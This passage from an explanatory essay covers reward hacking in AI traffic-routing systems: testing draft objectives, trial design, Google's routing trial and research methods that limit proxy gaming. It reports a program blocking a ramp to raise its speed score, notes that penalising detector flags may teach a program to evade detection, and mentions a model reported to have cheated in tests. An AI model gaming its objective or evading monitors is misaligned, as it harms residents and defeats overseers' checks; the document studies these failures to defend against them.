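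A detector of this kind measures how much a program differs from the trusted one, and a program that has found better signal timings will also differ. If engineers penalise a program during training whenever the detector flags it, the program may learn to evade detection. The detector is more useful for choosing which simulations a person should watch.

### A test procedure

These results suggest five steps for testing a draft objective:

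1. Train a program on the objective with more computing time, finer controls and more vehicles than it will have on the road. If the objective has a loophole, the engineers want the program to find it in the simulator.
2. Record measures that the objective does not contain, such as the traffic on each street, the longest wait, the number of trips that never finish and the time fire engines take to get out.
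3. Repeat the test with weaker and stronger versions of the program, changing one capability at a time. These include network size, length of training, precision of the controls, quality of the data and the share of vehicles under control. Look for any point where the score improves and another measure gets worse.
4. Watch individual simulations, starting with those that score best and those that a detector ranks as strangest. Find the vehicle, street and hour that did worst in each.
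5. For each measure outside the objective, search for the worst result among all plans that score within, say, 1 per cent of the best. If one of those plans traps a car or fills a street, the objective does not prevent it, even if the program has not yet chosen that plan.

In the ramp case, measuring the longest wait would have revealed the problem, and so would watching a single simulation. In the earlier case of the two roads, much depends on the third step. If the program controls a tenth of the 6,000 vehicles during a test, it can send at most 600 a day down the residential street, which is within the 1,000-vehicle cap that the council considered. A program whose objective had no cap would pass that test and then fill the street once it controlled all the vehicles.

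*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) describes a simulator that takes three minutes to model a day in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 19 million trips and half the vehicles able to change route. The researchers raised the share of rerouting vehicles in steps of 10 per cent and compared the effects by type of road and by area. At three minutes per simulation, a council could test ten draft objectives at eleven levels of participation on four kinds of day in 22 hours, if each test needed only one simulation. A program that learns by trial and error may need thousands, so its engineers would have to do much of the training on a smaller model.

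A simulator is reliable only for what its makers have checked. Google's 2021 estimates for Salt Lake City, mentioned earlier, came from a simulation in which some vehicles switched from their usual routes to Google's. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) says the researchers compared simulated trip times with real ones from Google Maps. This comparison supports the model's travel times, but a model could leave out pedestrians and still match every trip time.

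People who know the streets can fill some of these gaps. Google's Project Green Light suggests changes to traffic-light timing, which city engineers can accept or reject. According to RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, Manchester's engineers ignored most of the suggestions, and Seattle reversed at least one change because it made things worse. The article says the system had no information about bus routes or a nearby school. Before any trial on real roads, the council should show the program's highest-ranked plans to its traffic engineers, bus operators and fire crews.

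### Why a trial should alternate days

Congestion makes it misleading to test new routes on real roads by giving them to some drivers at random and comparing those drivers with the rest. Li, Johari and colleagues (2023) explain in *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* that a change in some people's demand for a service also changes the congestion for everyone else.

Suppose 1,000 drivers use a main road that takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars, so each trip takes 30 minutes. Another road always takes 31 minutes. An app picks 200 drivers at random and sends them along the other road, which cuts the trip to 28 minutes for the 800 who stay on the main road. When the two groups are compared, rerouting appears to add three minutes to a trip. But everyone would have taken 30 minutes without it, so it added only one minute for the rerouted drivers and saved the others two.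 The average trip fell to 28.6 minutes.

A *switchback* trial avoids this by switching the whole city between the new system and the old one, for example on alternate days. All drivers are under the same system at any one time, and the researchers compare days. Strict daily alternation also balances the days of the week, because each weekday has the new system one week and the old one the next.

*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) tested such designs on data networks, where congestion causes the same problem. The researchers took data from a period when nothing had changed and checked which methods still showed an effect. None of the switchback designs did, but before-and-after comparisons showed false effects on most measures. A council can make the same check by labelling alternate days "new" and "old" for a few weeks before it changes anything.

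Alternating days works badly for measuring lasting effects. Suppose 20 children used to play on Alder Street after school. During a trial, 12 play there on days with diverted traffic and 14 on the other days, because some parents have decided the street is no longer safe. Comparing the two kinds of day would show a loss of two children, when the street has lost at least six. To measure street life, the council needs counts from before the trial and from similar streets outside it, and it has to keep the new traffic pattern in place for weeks at a time.

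The same problem affects drivers. In *Google'i eksperiment kasvatas suurlinnades liikluskiirust paar protsenti*, the Estonian commentator Kristjan Port notes that a large and lasting improvement in traffic attracts more cars, which can cancel out the improvement. People have little reason to change their travel habits for a road that is slightly faster on alternate days, so a switchback trial may overstate the benefit of a permanent scheme.

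### Google's ten-city trial

Google ran a trial of this kind in ten large US cities over six months, alternating daily between altered and ordinary routing. *Nature Cities* published the results in June 2026. In *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026), two of the engineers describe the trial as the first large study on real roads of whether navigation apps can reduce traffic congestion.

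In each city, the researchers chose about 100 road segments that were regularly congested. On treatment days, Google Maps added to the perceived cost of using them, which moved some trips to other routes. The alternatives had to have similar travel times and use similar types of road. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trips that Google observed received a different recommendation. These are the median effects over the ten cities:

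| Measure | Roads | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Targeted segments | Up about 2% |
| Rate of fuel use | Targeted segments | Down 0.5–1.0% |
| Speed | All affected segments | Up about 0.35% |
| Speed at the busiest times | All affected segments | Up about 0.5% |

The affected segments include those that received the extra traffic, so the improvement on the targeted segments did not come simply from moving the delay elsewhere. In Atlanta, for example, traffic moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city, each taking a small share. This agrees with an earlier model by Çolak, Lima and González. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* reports that drivers collectively save significant time even when routes give only moderate weight to the social good.

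Speeds on the targeted roads rose by 4.6 per cent in Los Angeles but by only about 0.5 per cent in some other cities, according to iPhoned's *Google Maps laat bewust níét de snelste route zien*. iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden* reports that the app sent some San Francisco drivers from Highway 101 to Interstate 280. Arora and Kreidieh estimate that the method could save thousands of tonnes of greenhouse gases per city per year. iCulture notes that this is a calculation of what long-term use might achieve and that nobody measured such a saving during the trial.

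Infostart's *Kísérlet* (2026) reports that drivers who stayed on the original roads gained a little time and those who changed route lost a little. RedState puts the loss at about 30 seconds a trip and the average saving at 0.25 per cent of a trip. If that average covers all drivers, a typical trip takes 20 minutes and 2 in every 100 drivers change route, then 100 drivers save 300 seconds in total. The two who change route lose 60 seconds between them, so the other 98 gain 360, or just under four seconds each. Each driver who changes route therefore loses about eight times as much time as each of the others gains.

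Google chose the congested segments in advance, so a commuter whose usual route crossed one could have lost 30 seconds on many treatment days, though hardly anyone would object to losing that much once. Arora and Kreidieh give no figures for how often the same drivers lost out. A council could find out by adding up each participant's gains and losses over the whole trial.

### What the trial left open

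Arora and Kreidieh report only speeds, travel times, fuel use and emissions, so their results don't cover crashes, residents' exposure to exhaust or noise, or how the effects differed between rich and poor districts. They say the roads around the edge had lower overall emissions even when they carried more vehicles, but the results they present are percentage changes in speeds and emission rates. Total emissions can rise even when the rate falls. For example, if each vehicle on a road burns 1 per cent less fuel but there are 3 per cent more vehicles, the people living there get about 2 per cent more exhaust.

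The trial could not easily have measured the effect on crashes, because serious ones are too rare. A city with 100 a year would expect about 25 on treatment days and 25 on control days over six months. The difference would have to reach about 14 for the researchers to be reasonably sure it was not chance, so they would probably miss an increase of a quarter.

One answer is to count a more common event, such as hard braking, which Google Research's *Introducing Mobility AI* says is strongly correlated with crashes. If there were 10,000 such events on each kind of day, and they were independent, a difference of 3 per cent would be clear. The council should monitor hard braking but leave it out of the score, since a program could reduce it by sending cars along roads where people no longer walk because of the traffic.

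California has decided to study some of what the trial left out. In September 2026, the governor signed AB 2015, a law on navigation apps. Streetsblog California's *Legislative Update* (2026) describes it as helping cities by stopping apps from sending through traffic onto slow streets. El Comercio's *California pone en la mira a Google Maps, Waze y otras apps*, which gives more detail, says the law does not require apps to change their routes but orders a pilot study of displaced traffic, road surface damage, crashes and emergency response times, with a report due by January 2029. A city planning its own trial could measure the same four things, and should add noise and street life.

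The drivers' consent is also in doubt. Port and RedState say that drivers did not know about the trial, while iPhoned reports only that it remained unclear whether Google had told them. According to iPhoned, Google would not tell the news site SFGate whether local authorities knew.

A practical reason not to tell drivers which days are treatment days is that some of them would ignore the altered routes. A council can still announce the trial in advance, explain that some trips will take longer and let people opt out. If many opt out, the trial will show a smaller benefit, but that result will be a better estimate of what a voluntary scheme can achieve. Residents cannot opt out of traffic on their street, so the council should consult them before it chooses the roads.

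Outsiders also have limited ways to check the results. RedState notes that all the paper's authors work or used to work for Google Research, and that the company keeps the trip and traffic data confidential, although it released the statistical code and the paper was peer reviewed. When a company runs a trial for a council, the council should require it to give the data to an independent analyst.

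The trial's main limitation as a guide for the city's system is that it changed routes very little. The rule about similar roads largely prevented detours like the ones that brought highway traffic into Leonia. Without that rule, the same objective might have produced them. Because fewer than 2 per cent of trips changed, the trial also can't show what would happen if a program controlled most of the traffic. In the simulations by Cornacchia and colleagues, some benefits first grew and then shrank as the share of drivers following an app increased.

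### When to stop a trial and change the objective

The council should decide what would end a trial before it begins, when nobody yet has a result to defend. It could start with rules like these:

| What happens | What the council does |
|---|---|
| A plan blocks the fire station, delays an ambulance beyond an agreed limit or breaks a traffic law | Returns to ordinary routing at once |
| Traffic exceeds a street's cap, or a trip starts more than half an hour late | Withdraws the plan until engineers find the cause |
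| A measure outside the objective worsens by more than an agreed margin | Keeps the trial at its present size and investigates |
| The score improves suddenly and nobody can explain why | Does the same, and has people watch what the vehicles are doing |
| The score has not improved by the planned end date | Ends the trial |

The list includes unexplained improvements because, when the larger neural networks began to block the ramp, their training score rose sharply. An engineer who investigated only bad results would have welcomed the change.

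The rules treat a blocked fire station differently from a worse statistic because a statistic can worsen by chance. If the council tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent, so a trial that stopped at every alarm would probably end early even if the system did no harm. The margins also have to be large enough for the trial to detect. On the figures above, a six-month trial could not distinguish a 10 per cent rise in serious crashes from chance, so a rule to stop at that margin would not protect anyone.

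The council should finish the trial before making the scheme permanent, even if early results are good. Savings in travel time appear on the first day, but it may take months for children to stop using a street or for its shops to close. If residents say that their street has become worse while the score has improved, the council should check whether the objective is wrong. Relying on complaints alone can also mislead the council, because people whose gardens become quieter seldom write to say so. It should therefore survey random samples of residents on the roads that gained traffic and on those that lost it.

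Forbidding the particular behaviour that engineers saw may not fix the underlying fault. If they banned stopping on the ramp, the program could let the car crawl along at 5 km/h without ever merging, and the average speed would be 85.75 km/h, slightly higher than when the car stood still. If the objective were instead to minimise total journey time, including unfinished trips, blocking the ramp would score worse than merging, with a total of at least 2,120 seconds compared with 1,800.

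The engineers need to rerun all the simulator tests whenever they revise the objective, since the change may open a new loophole. They should include every situation that has exposed a fault in later tests. They also need to replace any measure that they move into the objective, because it can no longer serve as an independent check. For example, if the council starts to reward the program for the number of people on the pavement, the engineers need another measure of street life.

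When the trial resumes, the council can increase the share of traffic in steps, perhaps from 2 per cent to 5, 10 and 25, and wait at each step for the slower effects to appear. It should also repeat the tests whenever engineers install a stronger program, better sensors or new controls, because any of these can allow the program to exploit a loophole that the previous version never found. If each revision only leads to another loophole, the council should reduce what the program controls, for instance by letting it set signal timings but not send traffic down residential streets.

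## Systems that allow for values nobody stated

A test reveals a missing value only if someone measures it or happens to notice its loss. If nobody in the city thinks of children's play, a routing program could pass every test and still fill Alder Street with traffic. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a program careful about things its objective leaves out.

### Staying close to ordinary traffic

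A score often looks sensible because it works for the traffic its designers have in mind. When people drive normally, a higher average speed usually means shorter journeys, so speed seems a fair measure of good traffic. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this idea to define reward hacking. The definition starts with a *reference policy*, a known and acceptable way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. A score is a proxy if it has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking happens when a program optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

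The program that blocked the ramp fits this definition, and it did so by creating a situation that human drivers hardly ever create. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise departures from the reference policy. The program maximises

*J* − *λ*√*D*, where *D* = Σ *p*²/*q* − 1 and *λ* = *σ*√(1 − *r*²).

*J* is the program's average proxy score. *p* is the share of time the program spends in each combination of situation and action, and *q* is the same share under the reference policy. *D* is 0 if the two behave identically and becomes very large if the program often does something the reference policy rarely does. *σ* is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. The penalty increases as the correlation weakens.

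In an invented example, engineers sort the hours of ordinary traffic by where most vehicles go. The score omits street life and the true value includes it:

| Where most vehicles go | Share of hours | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One congested main road | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Several main roads | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| A residential street | 1% | 2 | −5 |

The correlation is 0.43, so *λ* is 0.47. The program then compares plans like these:

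| Plan | Score | Penalty | Score after penalty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Always several main roads | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Always the residential street | 2.00 | 4.66 | −2.66 | −5.00 |
| Several main roads for 96% of hours, the residential street for 4% | 1.04 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The penalty stops the program from filling the residential street every hour. The program instead chooses the last plan, which is better than ordinary traffic but fills the street four times as often.

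Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a program that maximises the penalised score does at least as well as the reference policy, though not necessarily better, if *r* is correct and the program enters only situations that the reference policy also enters. Copying the reference policy incurs no penalty, so the program departs from it only if the gain in score outweighs the largest loss that the correlation allows.

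They tested the method on the merging traffic from the earlier experiments, with a score based on average speed:

| Program | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Human-like driving (the reference policy) | −2.28 |
| Trained on the speed-based score, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Trained on the speed-based score, with the penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

The penalty prevented the disaster and achieved 84 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. But the researchers chose the penalty size that gave the most true reward. A city could not do this because it has no formula for its true reward.

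The penalty covers situations as well as actions because small changes in action can add up. In a diabetes simulation, a program that gave slightly less insulin at each step drove glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Similarly, suppose each of 6,000 drivers normally has a 5 per cent chance of taking a residential street, and a routing program raises it to 10 per cent. No driver's behaviour has changed much, but traffic on the street doubles from about 300 vehicles a day to about 600, which drivers choosing independently at the usual rate would practically never produce. The city would therefore have to compare the traffic on each street with its usual level, not just check the advice to each driver.

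### Preparing for the worst

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more cautious approach. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the reference policy. For any program, they find the one that gives it the lowest result, and they train the program to make that lowest result as high as possible. If *m* is the program's average proxy score, rescaled so that the reference policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the worst case is

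*r* · *m* − √(1 − *r*²) · √(*D* − *m*²).

The second term penalises only the part of the departure that the proxy doesn't account for. In a variant, the engineers also supply a list of features, such as speed and the gap between vehicles, and the method considers only weighted sums of those features.

These are the results in the same traffic simulation, on a different scale from Laidlaw's:

| Program | True reward | Worst-case reward |
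|---|---|---|
| Human-like driving | −1,004 | 0 |
| Laidlaw's penalty | −666 | About −19,600 |
| Worst-case method | −750 | −268 |
| Worst-case method with a feature list | −675 | About −11,900 |

The worst-case method achieved three quarters of the improvement that Laidlaw's penalty did, but its worst case was far better. That trade is worthwhile only if the city thinks its true objective might be one of the bad cases. The method's worst-case score of −268 is still well below that of the human-like reference policy, which is zero by construction. A perfectly trained program would never score below zero, because it could always copy the reference policy, so the training had not fully solved the problem.

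The variant performed worse when its feature list was incomplete. On a narrower test that considered only weighted sums of features, its worst case was 0.20 above human-like driving when the test used the features on the variant's list. When Liu and colleagues replaced speed with commute time, which was not on the list, the worst case fell to 0.12 below human-like driving. The city would face the same risk if it listed health and travel time but left out street life.

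Both methods also need a value for *r*. Liu and colleagues trained their main program with nine assumed values, from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 led to better traffic than human-like driving. A low value makes the program guard against implausibly bad rewards, and a high one makes it rely too much on the score. However, they were able to pick 0.3 without using the true reward, by choosing the value with the best worst-case result.

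They also suggest estimating *r* from a sample of situations for which people supply the true reward. This would suit the city because residents could rate particular hours of traffic without having to explain what they value. But a random sample can miss rare situations. In the invented example, a sample of 100 hours has a 37 per cent chance of including none in which the residential street is full. The score and the residents' ratings would then agree perfectly, so the engineers would estimate *r* as 1, the penalty would disappear, and the program would fill the street. The engineers should therefore deliberately ask about unusual hours and correct the estimate for how rare those hours are.

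### When ordinary driving is a poor standard

A reference policy can omit values too. Ordinary drivers speed, and five of them passed the stopped school bus in Austin along with the Waymo. In Leonia, blocked driveways would count as normal if the reference were a record of traffic made after the navigation apps arrived. Legal duties therefore still need to be set as hard constraints, whatever drivers usually do.

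Ordinary traffic patterns also determine who is harmed. Suppose 300 of the 6,000 vehicles in the two-road case normally use the residential street. A program that could at most double that number would save 2.9 QALYs a year, compared with 55.6 if it could move all the vehicles there. The 20,000 people near the motorway could fairly object that the city was protecting an arrangement nobody had chosen. Like the detector that Pan and colleagues tested, the penalty also counts against useful changes, such as better signal timings.

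A better reference policy would use days of traffic that residents, bus operators and the fire service had reviewed and accepted. People can accept a day's traffic without listing every value it respected, which is the main advantage of these methods over writing values into the score. The council should not automatically replace the reference with last year's traffic, because a program allowed to double the street's traffic each year could then raise it from 300 vehicles to 4,800 in four years without breaking the rule.

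### Treating the objective as evidence

Staying near ordinary traffic gives little guidance on a kind of road the city has never had. Stuart Russell's remedy for the Midas problem can help, which is for a machine to treat a request as evidence of what people want. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, turns this idea into a method. The program assumes that its designers chose a score that worked well in the setting they had in mind, and infers from it what they might have wanted.

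Suppose designers tested a travel-time score on a map of main roads and side streets. The city then opens a shared square, where pedestrians and vehicles use the same paving. With invented numbers, the method would work like this:

1. **List the possible true objectives.** A vehicle crossing the square might do as much harm as 0, 2 or 9 extra minutes of travel, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. A vehicle on a side street might do as much harm as 0 or 5 extra minutes, with equal probabilities.
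2. **Estimate how likely the designers were to choose this score in each case.** On the test map, the score sent cars down side streets. If that did no harm, the designers had an 80 per cent chance of choosing the score. If it was as bad as 5 minutes, they would probably have noticed, so the chance was only 10 per cent.
3. **Update the probabilities.** The program is now 89 per cent sure that side-street traffic does no extra harm. It has learned nothing about the square, because the test map didn't have one and the designers would have been equally likely to choose the score in all three cases.
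4. **Plan cautiously.** Crossing the square saves 4 minutes and does an average of 1.5 minutes' harm, so a program that used the average would cross it. A cautious program avoids the square because the harm might be 9 minutes.

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method reduced reward hacking in experiments. But it needs a good deal of information in advance, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out. The right-hand column gives the equivalents for the city:

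| What the program needs | In the city |
|---|---|
| The setting the designers had in mind | The map and simulator they used |
| The scores they could have chosen | For example, every mix of weights on time, crashes and exhaust |
| How they choose a score | How reliably they notice a bad result |
| The possible true objectives and their starting probabilities | How much harm a vehicle on each kind of road might do |

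The map also has to mark the square as something new. If it lists the square as a side street, the program will send traffic across it with 89 per cent confidence.

Alder Street is a harder case than the square because the designers would have had it on their map. If their simulator showed only vehicles, they would have seen nothing wrong with 600 an hour there, and the program would treat their approval as evidence that the traffic did no harm. Although inverse reward design can make a program careful in places the designers never considered, it can also make the program overconfident about values they overlooked in places they considered.

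The engineers can correct some of this by giving the program data on what the designers could see. If the simulator had no pedestrians, the designers would have been just as likely to approve the score whether or not traffic harmed people on the pavement. Step 2 should then use an 80 per cent chance of approval for both possibilities, and the program would still give them equal probability when assessing side streets.

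*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designers' task easier by letting them write a separate score for each setting. The program then looks for a true objective that would explain all the scores. The city could write one score for motorways, another for school streets and another for shared squares, so nobody would have to find weights that worked everywhere.

The method assumes that the designers write each score independently, given what they want. If three independent scores each favour, by two to one, the view that quiet streets matter, together they favour it by eight to one. But if an engineer made the second and third scores by copying the first, together they favour it by only two to one. The city should have different people write the scores, including some who know the streets.

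### Asking before acting

A program that knows it is uncertain can also ask. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* describes a form of inverse reward design in which the system questions the user about the situations it is most unsure of. On the shared square, a reliable answer would let the program cross if the harm was 0 or 2 minutes and stay away if it was 9. Before it hears the answer, the program can expect to save an average of 3 minutes per vehicle:

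0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.

A cautious program that can't ask saves no travel time. With 600 vehicles an hour, getting one answer therefore saves about 30 vehicle-hours of travel every hour. A program that crosses without asking saves 2.5 minutes on average after allowing for the harm, but it has a 10 per cent chance of causing more harm than the time saved is worth.

How much asking helps depends on how quickly an answer comes and who gives it. Waymo's cars had both problems, with the backlog of requests in San Francisco and the wrong answer in Austin. The city's program should ask people who know the place, once for each kind of road and before it needs the answer. If a lorry breaks down and nobody has answered yet, the program needs a safe default, such as keeping to traffic levels that residents have already accepted.

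Researchers have also developed *assistance games*, in which a person stays involved and the system's success depends on that person's true objective. Liu and colleagues note that this removes the incentive to deceive the person, since the system gains nothing by asking a misleading question. The system still needs a model of how people's answers relate to what they want, because a resident who says "fine" to a few extra cars may not be agreeing to 600 an hour.

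Asking also fails when the program doesn't know there is anything to ask about. If none of its possible objectives includes children's play, it can be certain about Alder Street and still be wrong. Comparing plans with a reference policy can help. Whenever a plan would give a street more than, say, twice its usual traffic, the program could ask the residents whether they object. The question doesn't have to name a value, so residents can bring up play even if no engineer thought of it.

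### Language models that write the objective

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people care about, so a council might ask one to turn a plain description of the task into a score. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested this with Google's Gemini 3. In the simplest version, the model received a description of the task and wrote the reward function as code.

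They also designed a longer procedure called EARS. One copy of the model plays a stakeholder, another plays a facilitator, and the two copies discuss what people might want from the system. They drop any aim that the available data cannot measure and turn the rest into a short list of features. The procedure then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes that differ in at most two features, such as faster traffic with smaller gaps and slower traffic with larger ones. A person or another copy of the model picks the better outcome in each pair, and the procedure finds weights that fit these choices. It requires no real or simulated driving.

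The researchers compared each resulting reward function with a true one they already had. They used both to rank 500 simulated runs and measured the agreement on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. In traffic, one true reward was simply average speed. The other also required safe distances and gentle acceleration:

| True reward | Description given to the model | Direct request | EARS |
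|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | Realistic | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average speed | Very detailed | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Speed and safe distances | Realistic | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| Speed and safe distances | Very detailed | 0.17 | 0.20 |

An agreement of 0.27 means the reward function put about 64 per cent of pairs of runs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each figure is an average of only three attempts, so the gap between the two methods on the harder goal is uncertain. Both did badly, even with a description more detailed than a person would probably write.

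EARS did much better on some other tasks. For one diabetes goal with a realistic description, agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.85. Asking about particular trade-offs can therefore reveal information that a model misses when it writes the whole function at once. But in this part of the study the model answered the questions itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can sensibly compare invented outcomes, some of them impossible.

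The traffic goal that the model reproduced best, average speed, is also the one that led to the blocked ramp. The model turned the description into code faithfully, but that doesn't help if the description uses the wrong measure. The study was not designed to test whether the model would notice such a mistake. If the model had added a concern for drivers stuck on the ramp, its agreement with the speed reward might have fallen.

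The step that drops unmeasurable aims is a particular risk for Alder Street. The model playing the stakeholder might well list children's play, but the procedure would drop it because the city's system receives no data about front gardens or pavements. Engineers who use such a procedure should record everything it discards, so that the council can install an instrument, commission a survey or protect the value with a constraint.

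### Knowing a value and acting on it

Some people would say that capable AI has made this problem obsolete. If asked about sending 600 vehicles an hour down a narrow residential street, a modern language model would probably mention children, noise and the fire station, even if the question didn't. If the model already understands what the council left out, the council would not need to write everything down.

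This is a good argument for using such a model to look for omissions. Asking one which people a plan might harm takes little effort, and the answer may include something that the engineers missed. But general knowledge about streets isn't enough to establish whether children play on this one at four o'clock, or how much their play is worth. In the two-road case, a small change in the figure for that worth can decide whether the street is full or empty. If the councillors themselves disagree about the figure, there may be no intended answer for a model to infer.

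A language model that can predict what people want may still not act on it. If the city uses a separate program to choose routes, that program maximises its score regardless of what the language model can predict. If the language model chooses the routes itself, its training may have rewarded something other than what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a small language model to score well with an imperfect automatic judge, then had a stronger judge rate the results. The rating fell from 16.37 before this training to 9.16 after it, because the training rewarded worse answers than the model could already write. When they added their penalty to the training, the rating rose to 16.94 instead.

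That model was far weaker than current ones, so a defender of the argument could expect a more capable system to do better. But METR, which tests AI models, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in its tests.

A council can test separately whether the model recognises a plan's harms and whether it avoids plans that cause them. Engineers show the model 100 plans and ask how each would affect the people nearby. In a separate session, they ask it to choose routes under the city's score and count how often it selects a plan whose harms it had described. Suppose it identifies the loss of street life in 95 of the plans and still selects 60 of those when the score favours them. Teaching the model more about streets would help little, and the council would need to change the objective or the training. If the model had identified the loss in only 20 plans, the council would start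 by giving it better information about the streets.

The council could also use the model to evaluate the routing program's plans. The engineers should use these evaluations to choose which plans people review before any traffic is rerouted. They should not include them in the program's reward, because the program could exploit the model's mistakes.
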